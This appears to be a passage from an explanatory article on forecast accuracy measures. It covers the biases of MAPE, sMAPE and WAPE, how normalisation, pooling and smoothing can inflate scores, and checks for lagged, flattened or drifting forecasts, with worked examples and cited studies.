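A shop that stocked the amount that minimizes MAPE would hold less than a quarter of its average demand. Always forecasting zero also gives a lower MAPE than forecasting the median or the mean.

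Gneiting shows how misleading MAPE can be for comparing forecasters. In his simulation, three forecasters predict a volatile asset value 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process and always forecasts the true mean, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist's MAPE is only about an eighteenth of the statistician's. Outcomes very close to zero are so common in this process that a smaller positive forecast always has a lower MAPE. A forecaster who predicts 0.0000000001 every day has a MAPE of 100 per cent, far below the other three.

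Choosing among models by MAPE favours those that forecast too low, as Tofallis argues in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*. Lowering a model's forecasts can reduce its MAPE without any new information. For a lognormal outcome whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, forecasting the mean gives an expected MAPE of about 50 per cent, and cutting that forecast by 10 per cent reduces the MAPE to about 44 per cent. A model trained to minimise squared error estimates the mean, so MAPE puts it at a disadvantage against a model trained on percentage errors, even if both have learned the same amount about the series.

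*Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* also points out that MAPE-optimal forecasts for the parts don't sum to the MAPE-optimal forecast for the total, which is a problem for companies that forecast at several levels. If two shops each have daily demand equal to the roll of a die, the best forecast under MAPE is 2 for each shop, or 4 in total, but 6 for their combined demand. Their average combined demand is 7.

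The mean is not the right forecast for every purpose. Kolassa's commentary on the M4 forecasting competition states the general point in its title, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). Gneiting advises either telling forecasters in advance which measure will be used to score them, or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and choosing a measure that rewards it. MAPE is a sensible choice only for someone who wants the low forecast it rewards, which few planners do.

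### Symmetric and weighted versions

The best-known repair is the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which adds the forecast to the denominator:

sMAPE = 200 × average of |y − f| / (|y| + |f|).

Unlike MAPE, sMAPE stays the same when the forecast and the outcome are swapped, and no single error can exceed 200 per cent. It also favours low forecasts less strongly. In the lognormal example with log-mean 0, the sMAPE-optimal forecast is the median of 1, and for the die it is 4, slightly above the average. But sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, whereas MAPE treats them equally. If the outcome is 10, a forecast of 9 gives an sMAPE of 10.5 per cent and a forecast of 11 gives 9.5 per cent.

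Zeros remain a problem for sMAPE. If the outcome is zero, any positive forecast has an error of 200 per cent, whether it is 0.1 or 1,000, and a forecast of zero has an undefined score without a special rule. In *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, Kolassa (2026) calls the measure "either unnecessary or dangerous". He adds that, for count data, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is always a whole number, and is zero when sales are rare enough.

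sMAPE works no better on data with both positive and negative values. *Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* (2025) uses it for changes in employment because MAPE gave huge values near zero. But when the forecast f and the outcome y have opposite signs, |y − f| equals |y| + |f|, so the error is always 200 per cent. Forecasting a loss of 10 jobs when employers add 10 gives the same sMAPE as forecasting a loss of 10,000 when they add 10,000. Published sMAPE values may also not be comparable, since early papers left out some of the absolute values in the formula. Hyndman could not reproduce the published results of the M3 forecasting competition with any of the definitions.

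Other variants have their own biases. Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome rewards forecasts that are too high. In the lognormal example, the forecast with the lowest expected error becomes 2.72. Some variants set a minimum for the denominator, but Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a suitable minimum depends on the units of the series. In 2025, Slawek Smyl published a new "sparse-proof" version in Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners. In a reply published with it, Kolassa recommended using simulations to find out how any such measure behaves. Tofallis proposes the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome, which treats forecasts of double and half the outcome as equally wrong but requires both forecast and outcome to be positive.

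The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE, also called wMAPE) divides only once, after adding up the errors:

WAPE = 100 × (sum of |y − f|) / (sum of |y|).

For positive data, the WAPE is the MAE divided by the average outcome. In the electricity example, the errors add up to 20 euros and the prices to 151 euros, so the WAPE is 13 per cent instead of 132.5. The WAPE can still be calculated when a single outcome is zero, and it includes the full absolute error of a missed peak. For a company with many products, the WAPE over all products combined differs from the average of the products' separate WAPEs, so a report has to state which one it gives.

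WAPE is a rescaled MAE, so forecasting the median minimises it, and the median is zero for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days. In the intermittent series of Ebrahim and colleagues, 30 per cent of periods have sales, averaging 5 units, so mean demand is 1.5 units per period. Forecasting 1.5 every time gives a WAPE of about 140 per cent, while forecasting zero gives 100 per cent. *Error measures* recommends squared errors for such data because forecasting the mean minimises them.

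WAPE can also mislead when the level of the series changes during the test. A strong upward trend raises the denominator applied to every period, so an early error looks smaller than it would have at the time. MAPE avoids this by dividing each error by that period's actual value. Neither WAPE nor sMAPE helps when the level of a series is high relative to its movements. In the town where the forecast is 10 °C every day, WAPE, sMAPE and MAPE would all be about 2.8 per cent in kelvin.

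### When MAPE is safe to use

MAPE has remained popular for good reasons. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used absolute percentage errors, more than used squared or absolute errors. *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* attributes MAPE's popularity to its simplicity. A sales manager can understand "wrong by 4 per cent on average" without knowing the units or the size of the business, whereas MASE, which scales the error by that of a naive forecast, takes some explaining. Hewamalage and colleagues note that percentage errors were meant for inventory series with very high volumes and sales in every period, where a percentage corresponds to a share of the business lost.

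Percentages are also useful when large and small units should count equally. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, an article by the retail-software company Blue Yonder, accepts them for comparisons such as forecasts of countries' economic output, where a 2 per cent error matters as much for a small economy as for a large one. The article rejects MAPE for daily sales of single products in single shops, where a 90 per cent error can amount to one tin of tuna.

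MAPE is therefore reasonable for a quantity with a meaningful zero if all outcomes are well above zero and the importance of an error depends roughly on its size relative to the outcome. The outcomes must also be fairly predictable, because MAPE favours lower forecasts as uncertainty grows. For a lognormal outcome, the MAPE-optimal forecast is the mean multiplied by exp(−1.5s²), where s is the standard deviation of the outcome's logarithm, given what the forecaster knows. With s = 0.02, a plausible value for the next day's load on a national grid, the forecast is a negligible 0.06 per cent below the mean. The gap grows to 1.5 per cent with s = 0.1, 13 per cent with s = 0.3 and 78 per cent with s = 1.

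Even then, a MAPE should be reported alongside the MAPE of a simple forecast. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a survey of accuracy measures from the business school INSEAD, already used the difference between a method's MAPE and a naive forecast's.

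## How do rescaling, smoothing and pooling change a score?

Switching from Celsius to kelvin changes the MAPE but not the quality of the forecasts. Developers often make larger changes to their data before computing a score, such as rescaling each series to a standard range, smoothing out noise, or pooling several series. Any of these steps can improve the score without improving the forecasts.

### Changes of units

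Suppose a developer multiplies every outcome y and forecast f by a positive number a, then adds a constant c. The constant cancels out of each error y − f, so the new errors are a times the old ones.

| Score | Effect of multiplying by a | Effect of adding c |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, RMSE | a times as large | none |
| Mean squared error (MSE), the square of the RMSE | a² times as large | none |
| MAPE, WAPE | none | changes |
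| R-squared, squared correlation | none | none |

Tyralis and Papacharalampous note that users prefer relative measures such as R-squared for this reason. Taking logarithms does more than change the units, and it can alter every score in the table.

Min-max scaling, a common method, subtracts the smallest training value and divides by the range, so that the training data run from 0 to 1. An error on this scale has to be converted back to the original units before it can be interpreted. For a share that traded between $50 and $250 in the training period, an error of 0.02 is $4. If the price moves by $2 on an average day, the naive forecast has an average error of 0.01, half as large. For a share that traded between $100 and $110, an error of 0.02 is only 20 cents. The range also depends on just two observations, so one faulty record of $1,050 in the first share's training data would increase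 the range to $1,000 and reduce the same $4 error to 0.004.

Squaring makes the numbers even smaller, since 0.02 squared is 0.0004. *A Survey of Forex and Stock Price Prediction Using Deep Learning* (2021) sorts studies by MSE, in bands from below 0.01 to above 100, and names a study with an MSE below 0.01 as the best performer. Such a ranking can place a less accurate model above a more accurate one. For a share index with a training range of 3,000 points, an MSE of 0.01 on min-max data is an RMSE of 300 points, while an MSE of 100 on the original data is an RMSE of 10 points.

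*Dish-TS* (2023), a paper on series whose distribution shifts over time, computes errors in the original units and multiplies them by powers of ten for readability. For its multivariate forecasts of electricity use, it multiplies the MSE by 10⁻⁸ and the MAE by 10⁻³. The paper lists these factors, but a reader who overlooks them and takes the square root of the printed MSE will get an RMSE that is ten times too small relative to the printed MAE.

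### Standardised data

Standardising, or z-scoring, subtracts the training mean from each value and divides by the training standard deviation. MAPE is meaningless on standardised data because zero is just the training mean. If a grid load has a training mean of 1,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 100, a forecast of 1,020 for an outcome of 1,001 has an error of 1.9 per cent. After standardising, the forecast is 0.2 and the outcome is 0.01, so the error becomes 1,900 per cent. On standardised data, always forecasting the training mean gives a MAPE of 100 per cent, however close the outcomes are to it. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for pretrained forecasters, computes MSE and RMSE on standardised series but reports MAPE only for series that stay away from zero.

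The standardised MSE is easier to interpret. It is the original MSE divided by the training variance, while R-squared is 1 minus the original MSE divided by the test variance. If v is the test variance divided by the training variance, then

standardised MSE = (1 − R-squared) × v.

When the two variances match, an MSE of 0.2 means an R-squared of 0.8, with all the weaknesses of that score. When they differ, the same MSE can correspond to very different values of R-squared:

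| Test variance / training variance | R-squared if the standardised MSE is 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.95 |

Series that wander tend to have a smaller variance in the test period than in the training period because the test period is shorter. The expected variance of a random walk is proportional to its length, so if 70 per cent of the record is used for training and 20 per cent for testing, v is about 0.29. A standardised MSE of 0.2 then corresponds to an R-squared of only about 0.3.

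A long training period can make the standardised MSE small enough to look excellent, even if nobody can forecast the series. Over 5,000 training days, a random walk has a variance of about 833 times the variance of one daily step. The naive forecast, which repeats the last value, has an average squared error over the next 96 days of 48.5 times the step variance, so its standardised MSE is about 0.06.

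### How long-horizon benchmarks compute their errors

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace the usual test of long-horizon neural networks to the Informer model. The test uses a few public datasets, such as electricity transformer measurements (ETT) and weather records, and horizons of 96 to 720 steps. *FreqLite* (2026) follows this protocol. It standardises each variable with its training mean and standard deviation, then averages the squared errors over all horizon steps and variables. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) also averages errors over test windows, steps and variables, on the scale of the prepared data. It copies rival models' results from earlier papers if the input length and horizons match.

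Standardising makes this copying possible. Models tested on the same dataset and split have their errors divided by the same numbers, so comparing them is fair. Comparing errors between datasets is much less informative. *Dualformer* (Bai and Kawahara, 2026) reports a standardised MSE of 0.158 for its model on electricity use and 0.220 on weather, which suggests that the weather forecasts are worse. In original units, the model's WAPE is 9.5 per cent on electricity and 6.5 per cent on weather, which suggests the opposite. But WAPE is low for any variable with a high level, such as air pressure in millibars, so neither comparison shows which forecasts are better.

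Even the ranking of models on one dataset can depend on the scale. On the weather data, Bai and Kawahara give these averages over four horizons:

| Model | Standardised MSE | RMSE in original units |
|---|---|---|
| Dualformer | 0.220 | 41.70 |
| PatchTST | 0.221 | 43.22 |
| DLinear | 0.245 | 44.57 |
| iTransformer | 0.258 | 40.74 |

iTransformer is the worst of the four on the first measure and the best on the second. The dataset has 21 variables, and standardising gives them roughly equal weight, whereas in original units the variables with the largest numbers dominate. There is some reason to doubt the exact figures. On one dataset, the WAPE should be proportional to the MAE, but iTransformer has the highest MAE of the four and the second-lowest WAPE. A reversal of this kind is easy to produce, though. Suppose one variable has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 100. A model with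 errors of 0.5 and 60 beats a model with errors of 0.8 and 50 on standardised data, and loses to it in original units.

The pretrained forecasters tested in *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) each normalise data in their own way, so the paper instead computes all errors in original units and divides them by a single number per dataset. Because this number is the same for every model, it does not change the percentage by which one model improves on another, but the variables with the largest values still dominate the score.

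*Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2023) warns that standardised errors can look very low to readers who don't know the details. It therefore converts the forecasts back to their original scale and adds percentage errors. On ETTh2, one of the electricity-transformer datasets, six models had WAPEs between 21 and 47 per cent for forecasts of 336 steps. ETTh2's test data are also distributed differently from its training data, so subtracting the standardised MSE from 1 does not give R-squared.

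### Pooling several series

A developer can pool the forecasts and outcomes from all series and compute one R-squared, instead of scoring each series separately. Suppose one shop sells about 10 loaves a day and another about 110, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast for each shop is always its own mean. The forecasts explain none of the daily variation, so R-squared is 0 within each series. After pooling, the average squared error is still 1, but the overall mean is 60, which is 50 loaves from each shop's mean. The pooled variance is therefore 1 + 50² = 2,501, and the pooled R-squared is 1 − 1/2,501, or 0.9996.

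For series of equal length, the general formula is

pooled R-squared = 1 − (average squared error) / (average variance within series + variance of the series' means).

If the series have very different levels, the last term can hide large errors. A forecaster with an RMSE of 5 loaves in each shop would still have a pooled R-squared of 0.99, although its R-squared within each shop would be −24. Pooling is reasonable when the levels are unknown, for example when a hydrologist estimates the flow of rivers that have no gauges. But a shop's owner already knows from past sales whether it sells 10 loaves a day or 110.

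The same effect occurs within a single series if its level or variability changes. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) describes a river model with an R-squared of 0.77 in one period, 0.75 during a flood, and 0.80 over both. The paper proves that the overall R-squared can be higher than that of every part but never lower than the lowest. In one dry river basin, the model's R-squared was above 0.7 overall and below zero in four individual years. The MSE doesn't have this problem because it is an average, so its overall value always lies between the lowest and highest values for the parts.

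Klotz and colleagues also compute a version of R-squared that always divides by the variance of the training period, which equals 1 minus the standardised MSE used in the machine-learning benchmarks. In the dry basin, it varied less from year to year than the ordinary R-squared, and its overall value lay within the range of its yearly values. They use it mainly to show when a change in score comes from the denominator, and do not consider it truer than the ordinary R-squared.

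Hydrologists usually score each site separately and then summarise the results. *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) reports the median and mean R-squared across sites, and the number of sites where it is negative. All three are useful, since one site with a very low score can dominate the mean but barely affect the median. *RiverScan* (2026) converts its forecasts back to millimetres per day before scoring each gauge, and does not drop gauges with negative scores. But one of its summary measures treats all negative scores alike, so −0.1 counts the same as −50.

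Averaging R-squared across series changes which forecast scores best, because R-squared divides each series' squared error by that series' variance, which gives errors in calm periods more weight. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a river's dry and wet years are equally likely, and its daily flow has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 in dry years, and a mean of 10 and a variance of 25 in wet years. If a hydrologist scores each year separately and averages the results, the best constant forecast is (2 + 10/25) / (1 + 1/25), or about 2.3, although the mean flow is 6. The effect fades if each test period covers many dry and wet years.

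### Smoothed targets

Some developers smooth a series to remove noise and then have their model predict the smoothed series. This makes the prediction task easier, even if the smoothing uses only past data.

Smoothing the target can raise R-squared even when a model cannot predict the next value. If daily share returns are pure noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best forecast of tomorrow's return is 0, which has an R-squared of 0. If the target is instead the average return over the five days ending tomorrow, four of those returns are already known, so the best forecast is their sum divided by five. The error is one fifth of tomorrow's return and has a variance of 1/25, while the five-day average has a variance of 1/5. R-squared is therefore 1 − (1/25)/(1/5), or 0.8, and the RMSE falls from 1 to 0.2. With a 20-day average, R-squared would be 0.95. In both cases, converting the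 forecast of the average back into a forecast of tomorrow's return still gives 0.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto defend smooth forecasts, arguing that energy planners and investors may care more about a stable trend than about every fluctuation, and that pointwise errors penalise a model that deliberately ignores brief disturbances. But the forecast that minimises squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, which is usually smoother than the series itself, so squared error does not reward a model for chasing unpredictable noise. Their argument is stronger when the user's decision depends on a longer average. For example, a bakery that orders flour once a week can reasonably forecast its average sales over the next seven days. It knows none of those sales when it makes the forecast, and it can score a naive forecast on the same target.

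Measurement noise is another reason to want a smoothed target, because a faulty sensor's reading is not the true temperature. But if the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the forecasts, it adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected MSE. With a noise variance of 0.2, two forecasters with MSEs of 0.10 and 0.15 against the true temperature would have MSEs of 0.30 and 0.35 against the readings. Their order and difference stay the same, so the raw readings are good enough for a comparison.

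Smoothing only the training target is legitimate. A developer may believe that a model learns better from a series without spikes, and can check this by testing the model against the recorded values. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of linear models in which differencing and moving-average smoothing generally worked best for handling trends. They also warn against smoothing or normalising the whole series before splitting it into training and test sets, because this leaks future information into training.

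### Normalising for training and reporting

Normalisation is often necessary. *TSAQA* (2026), a set of questions about time series from 13 fields, standardises its series for numerical stability and to allow comparisons between fields. Standardising also keeps models from taking shortcuts based on the size of the numbers. Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested 11 models with 16 combinations of scaling, differencing and other reversible steps on about 29,000 series. Choosing the best combination for each series improved accuracy by about 27 to 87 per cent, depending on the model.

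Padilha and colleagues fitted these steps on training data only and could map every forecast back to the original scale. Mapping back can reveal large errors. When a model made erratic forecasts on data that had been differenced too many times, reversing a Box-Cox transformation (one of a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm) magnified the errors exponentially.

Scores also need a common scale before they can be averaged across series, because otherwise a series in the millions would dominate the average over a series in the tens. Padilha and colleagues use MASE for this. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark with 50 datasets, divides each model's score by that of the seasonal naive forecast. No divisor suits every series, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that dividing a series by its mean does not solve the scaling problem if the series has a strong trend.

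The training data can therefore be transformed as needed, but the forecasts should be converted back and compared with the outcomes as recorded. For a single series, the report should give the MAE or RMSE in original units. For several series, it should score each one separately before averaging, use the same divisors for every forecaster, including the naive forecast, and state the divisors and the period they come from. Readers can then convert a standardised score back to original units. If the training standard deviation is 100 megawatts, for example, a standardised MSE of 0.04 is an RMSE of 20 megawatts.

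## How can a forecaster score well and still miss turning points and timing?

An MAE or RMSE in original units is still an average, so forecasts with the same score can fail in different ways. A forecaster may copy the last value and predict every turning point one step late. It may flatten the peaks or miss a sudden change of level. If it uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones, it may drift further from the outcomes at each step. A few extra calculations can show which of these has happened. A late or flat forecast isn't always a sign of a fault, because when a series is hard to predict, the forecast with the lowest squared error is often late or flat.

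### Why late forecasts look good on a plot

In *How (not) to use Machine Learning for time series forecasting*, Flovik trained a neural network on 250 days of a simulated random walk that looked like a share index, then tested it on the days that followed. Nobody can predict the steps of a random walk, and the network was in effect repeating the previous day's value. Its forecasts still stayed close to the series on a plot, and R-squared was 0.89.

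Hewamalage and colleagues explain why such plots are misleading. Readers notice the horizontal distance between the two curves, but the forecast error is the vertical distance between them on the same date. On a chart 15 centimetres wide that covers 250 days, a one-day delay shifts the forecast curve by only 0.6 millimetres, but if the price falls by $8 that day, the forecast is wrong by $8.

One suggested check is a scatter plot of outcomes against forecasts, which removes the time axis. This may not be enough for a strongly autocorrelated series, since the scatter plot of Flovik's index also seemed to show a good match. The plot showed that the forecasts were useless only when Flovik had the model predict daily changes.

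Plots can also make a good forecast look bad. The best forecast of a random walk from a fixed origin is a flat line, which looks unrealistic because the real series will almost certainly not be flat.

### Testing for a lag

An analyst can test for a lag by correlating the forecasts with the outcomes of the same day, one day earlier, two days earlier and so on. A one-step naive forecast repeats the previous day's outcome, so its correlation peaks at exactly 1 at a lag of one day. The correlation for Flovik's network also peaked at a lag of one day.

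On a random walk the peak can be hard to see, because the levels on neighbouring days are almost equal, so all the correlations are close to 1. Correlating the day-to-day changes in the forecasts with those in the outcomes makes the peak much clearer. For the naive forecast, this correlation is about 0 on the same day and 1 at a lag of one day.

A peak at lag 1 does not prove that a better forecast exists. In a first-order autoregression, the best forecast is a fixed multiple of the last value plus a constant, so it also has a correlation of 1 with the previous outcome. The peak shows that the forecaster adds little to the last value. To find out whether what it adds is useful, score the predicted changes from the last known value, as described earlier. (The difference between two successive forecasts is a different quantity, and for a naive forecast it is just the previous day's actual change.)

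The errors themselves may also contain a pattern. The Ljung-Box test checks whether their first m autocorrelations are larger than chance would explain. With n errors and an autocorrelation of r at lag k, its statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) × sum of r² / (n − k), over lags k = 1 to m.

If the errors are independent, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Suppose a fault in the data feed makes a forecaster of a random walk repeat the value from two days ago. Each error is then the sum of two daily steps, and consecutive errors share one of those steps, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.5. With 100 forecasts and m = 1, Q is about 26, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84. Hewamalage and colleagues take such a result as a sign that the model needs improvement.

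The proper naive forecast passes this test on a random walk because its errors are independent steps, but the test has little power against small inefficiencies. In a first-order autoregression with p = 0.9, the naive forecast's errors have a lag-1 autocorrelation of only −0.05, and it would take about 1,500 forecasts to distinguish that from chance. The test also works only for one-step errors, because forecasts made several steps ahead from successive origins have overlapping errors, which are autocorrelated even if the forecasts are as good as possible.

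### When a smooth forecast is the best one

Forecasts often vary less than the outcomes. A simple check is to divide the standard deviation of the forecasts by that of the outcomes, which gives the k in the formula for test-set R-squared given earlier (the ratio of variances is k²). Squared error favors a ratio below 1, even for a good forecaster.

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a given correlation r, the formula gives the highest R-squared when k = r. If the outcomes have a variance of 1 and the forecasts are right on average, the expected squared error is then 1 − r². A forecast that varies as much as the outcome has k = 1 and an expected squared error of 2 − 2r.

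| Correlation with outcome | Squared error, best ratio (k = r) | Squared error, lifelike forecast (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 |

If the variance of the series is scaled to 1, always forecasting the mean gives a mean squared error of 1. A forecast that varies as much as the series does worse than this when its correlation with the series is below 0.5. Evaluators should therefore compare the correlation with the ratio of the forecasts' standard deviation to that of the series. If the correlation is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.2, the forecasts are too flat even for minimizing squared error, and multiplying their deviations from the mean by 2.5 would raise R-squared from 0.16 to 0.25. If both are 0.5, the forecasts still look flat, but stretching them would increase the squared error.

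The same reasoning applies to an event whose timing is uncertain. Suppose a shower will bring 10 millimetres of rain in one of three hours, each equally likely. One forecaster picks an hour and predicts 10 millimetres. If the hour is wrong, the squared errors add up to 200: 100 for the rain predicted in the wrong hour and 100 for the rain missed in the right one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Since the hour is wrong two times out of three, the expected total is 133. Predicting no rain at all gives 100, and predicting 3.3 millimetres in each hour gives 67, the lowest possible. This last forecast is the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows, but the rain will never actually fall evenly across the three hours.

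For a regular cycle, the cost of bad timing has a simple formula. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a 2026 paper on AI weather prediction, derives it for displaced weather features, and it works equally well for delays in time. If the forecast is an exact copy of a wave with period P, but d steps late, then over full cycles

R-squared = 2cos(360° × d/P) − 1.

A forecast that reproduces a daily temperature cycle exactly but one hour late has an R-squared of 0.93, and one that is two hours late has 0.73. At four hours, a sixth of the period, R-squared is zero, and the forecast is no better than a flat line at the mean. For a 12-hour cycle, R-squared reaches zero after a delay of only two hours. Minimising squared error therefore favours smoothing away short-lived features more than long ones.

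The effect occurs in AI weather models such as GraphCast, a neural network. Subich and colleagues report that its forecast of the winter storm Eunice, made three and a half days ahead, was too weak and too smooth. They retrained the model with a loss that penalises errors in the amount of variation separately from poor correlation. The retrained model realistically represented details as small as about 160 kilometres, compared with about 1,250 before, and gave better forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme winds.

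According to *Regional data-driven weather modeling with a global stretched-grid* (2024), smoothing a wind forecast lowers its RMSE but makes it less useful for warning of strong winds. A smooth forecast such as the conditional mean is right for someone whose loss grows with the squared error, but it is a poor description of what a storm might do. Prediction intervals can show how much the outcome might vary without making the point forecast worse.

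### Scoring peaks and extremes

Scoring only the peaks, an obvious remedy, encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who knows that only days above 35 °C will count has an incentive to predict a temperature above 35 °C every day, because false alarms are not penalized.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models' forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022 with those of HRES, a physics-based model used by the European weather centre ECMWF. HRES generally had the lowest squared error when they counted only the cases in which a record occurred. But it did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer horizons when they used a version of squared error that also counts false alarms.

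For heat records, pooled over horizons from one to ten days, the two kinds of mistake were as follows:

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

Neither ranking is neutral. The second score can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a comparable miss, though a miss may be the more serious error for a flood or heat warning. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes, and that most of the differences came from how often the models predicted extremes. A table of misses and false alarms lets users decide how much weight to give each error.

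### Separating shape from timing

Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, illustrate this problem using the example of a sudden drop. A forecast that misses the drop can have a similar mean squared error to one that predicts it slightly late or one that gets its size slightly wrong, yet it is useless to an operator who has to react to the drop.

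Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the difference in shape. It matches each point of the forecast with one or more points of the outcome, keeping both in order, and chooses the matching with the smallest total difference. In the rain example, a forecast of 10 millimetres in the wrong hour has a DTW distance of zero, because DTW can match its peak with the real one. With squared differences, the distance is 67 for the drizzle forecast and 100 for no rain. DTW therefore ranks the wrong-hour forecast above the drizzle forecast, while expected squared error ranks it below.

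DTW alone is a bad test for late forecasts because a naive forecast, which is a shifted copy of the series, gets a nearly perfect score. The temporal distortion index captures the delay by measuring how far apart in time the matched points are. DILATE, the training loss proposed by Le Guen and Thome, is a weighted sum of a shape term based on DTW and a timing term based on this index.

The experiments used two kinds of neural network, each trained on artificial steps, heartbeat recordings and road traffic. Training on DILATE gave better average shape and timing scores than training on squared error in all six experiments, though not every difference was statistically significant. In three of the six, it gave a worse squared error. For the simpler network on traffic data, the squared error tripled, while the DTW distance fell by only 6 per cent and the timing score barely changed. Training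 on DTW alone produced sharp forecasts whose timing was often far off.

*TILDE-Q* (2022), which proposes another training loss, points out that noise can disturb DTW's matching and that the matching works properly only if both series have the same range. A forecast that is always 50 units too high may appear to have a timing problem. A more direct check for turning points is to mark the large changes in both series and report how many steps early or late each predicted change is, and which changes the forecaster missed or predicted falsely.

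If small timing errors don't matter, another option is to score averages over several neighbouring points. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) averages over patches of a map to reduce the double penalty. In the rain example, the wrong-hour forecast and the drizzle forecast both have a three-hour total of 10 millimetres, so both score perfectly even though one predicts a downpour and the other drizzle.

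### Directional accuracy

Directional accuracy is the share of changes whose direction the forecaster predicts correctly. It seems well suited to detecting a forecast that copies the last value, since this naive forecast predicts no change and therefore no direction. It can also reveal a small advantage that barely shows in R-squared.

Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, derives a relation between the two for a random-walk baseline. Let p be the chance of predicting the direction correctly, and assume that this chance is the same for large and small moves. A forecaster who expects a rise should then predict the typical size of a move multiplied by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, to allow for being wrong. With p = 0.55, that is only a tenth of a typical move. Because the errors of an optimal forecast are uncorrelated with the forecast, its R-squared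 is the average squared forecast divided by the average squared change. This gives

R-squared = c(2p − 1)²,

where c depends on the distribution of the changes. It is about 0.64 for a normal distribution with constant volatility, and Zhang estimates 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500.

A forecaster who predicts moves of full typical size, without shrinking them, instead has an R-squared of c(4p − 3) under the same assumptions. With c = 0.55:

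| Directional accuracy | R-squared, optimal size | R-squared, full typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.55 |
| 55% | 0.0055 | −0.44 |
| 60% | 0.022 | −0.33 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A forecaster can therefore have a negative R-squared and still be skilled at predicting direction. Zhang's simulations, which combine artificial direction forecasts with real index returns, show the same pattern. Even optimally sized forecasts sometimes had a negative R-squared by chance. The relation between directional accuracy and R-squared does not hold if a forecaster is right more often on large moves, in which case R-squared can be much higher.

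Directional accuracy ignores the size of moves. Someone who gains $1 on each of six correct calls and loses $2 on each of four wrong ones is 60 per cent accurate but loses $2 overall. Directional accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline, and 50 per cent is a fair one only if rises and falls are equally common. Share prices, for example, have risen over most long periods.

*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) adapts TimesFM 2.5, an earlier version of Google's TimesFM-3, to share prices by training a small number of added weights. An early version of the adapted model misled its developers because it seemed to predict direction with about 80 per cent accuracy, a figure that came from only about 45 test windows. When Cheung recreated the conditions with many more shares, the adapted model was right 62.6 per cent of the time over 128 trading days, less often than always predicting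 a rise, which was right 70.4 per cent of the time.

A forecaster with no information could match that result. If prices rise in 70.4 per cent of cases and the forecaster randomly predicts a rise 80 per cent of the time, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 70.4 + 0.2 × 29.6, or 62 per cent.

Cheung then tested models on shares not seen in training, over three successive test periods. The main measure was excess accuracy, the model's accuracy minus that of always predicting a rise. For the model adapted to all sectors together, it was close to zero at most horizons, but at 128 days it was −1.7 percentage points for S&P 500 shares and −8.1 for NASDAQ-100 shares. Adapting TimesFM reduced its MAE on the S&P 500 shares from 16.31 to 15.15, but a simple baseline already had 15.56. On the NASDAQ-100 shares, the baseline was slightly better than the adapted model.

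The study has several limitations. It uses current members of each index, which leaves out many companies that did badly and so makes rises more common. It trained each model with only one random seed, and at 128 days the model and the always-up rule disagreed too rarely for a significance test. Excess accuracy is also a strict measure, because a forecaster can have some information about falls and still be right less often than one that always predicts a rise. Cheung also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on rises and the accuracy on falls, for which 50 per cent means no skill.

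### Drift and cumulative error

Many models predict one step ahead and reach longer horizons by treating each prediction as if it were the next observation, so small errors can build up. Suppose a series is 100 units above its mean and keeps 95 per cent of its distance from the mean at each step. After 30 steps, it is expected to be 21 units above the mean. A model that estimates 98 per cent instead will predict 55 units, and one that estimates 101 per cent will predict 135. After 365 steps, the first model's forecast is almost exactly at the mean, where the series is also expected to be, but the second model's is almost 3,800 units above it. Feeding predictions back is therefore most dangerous when the model's forecasts do not return to a stable level.

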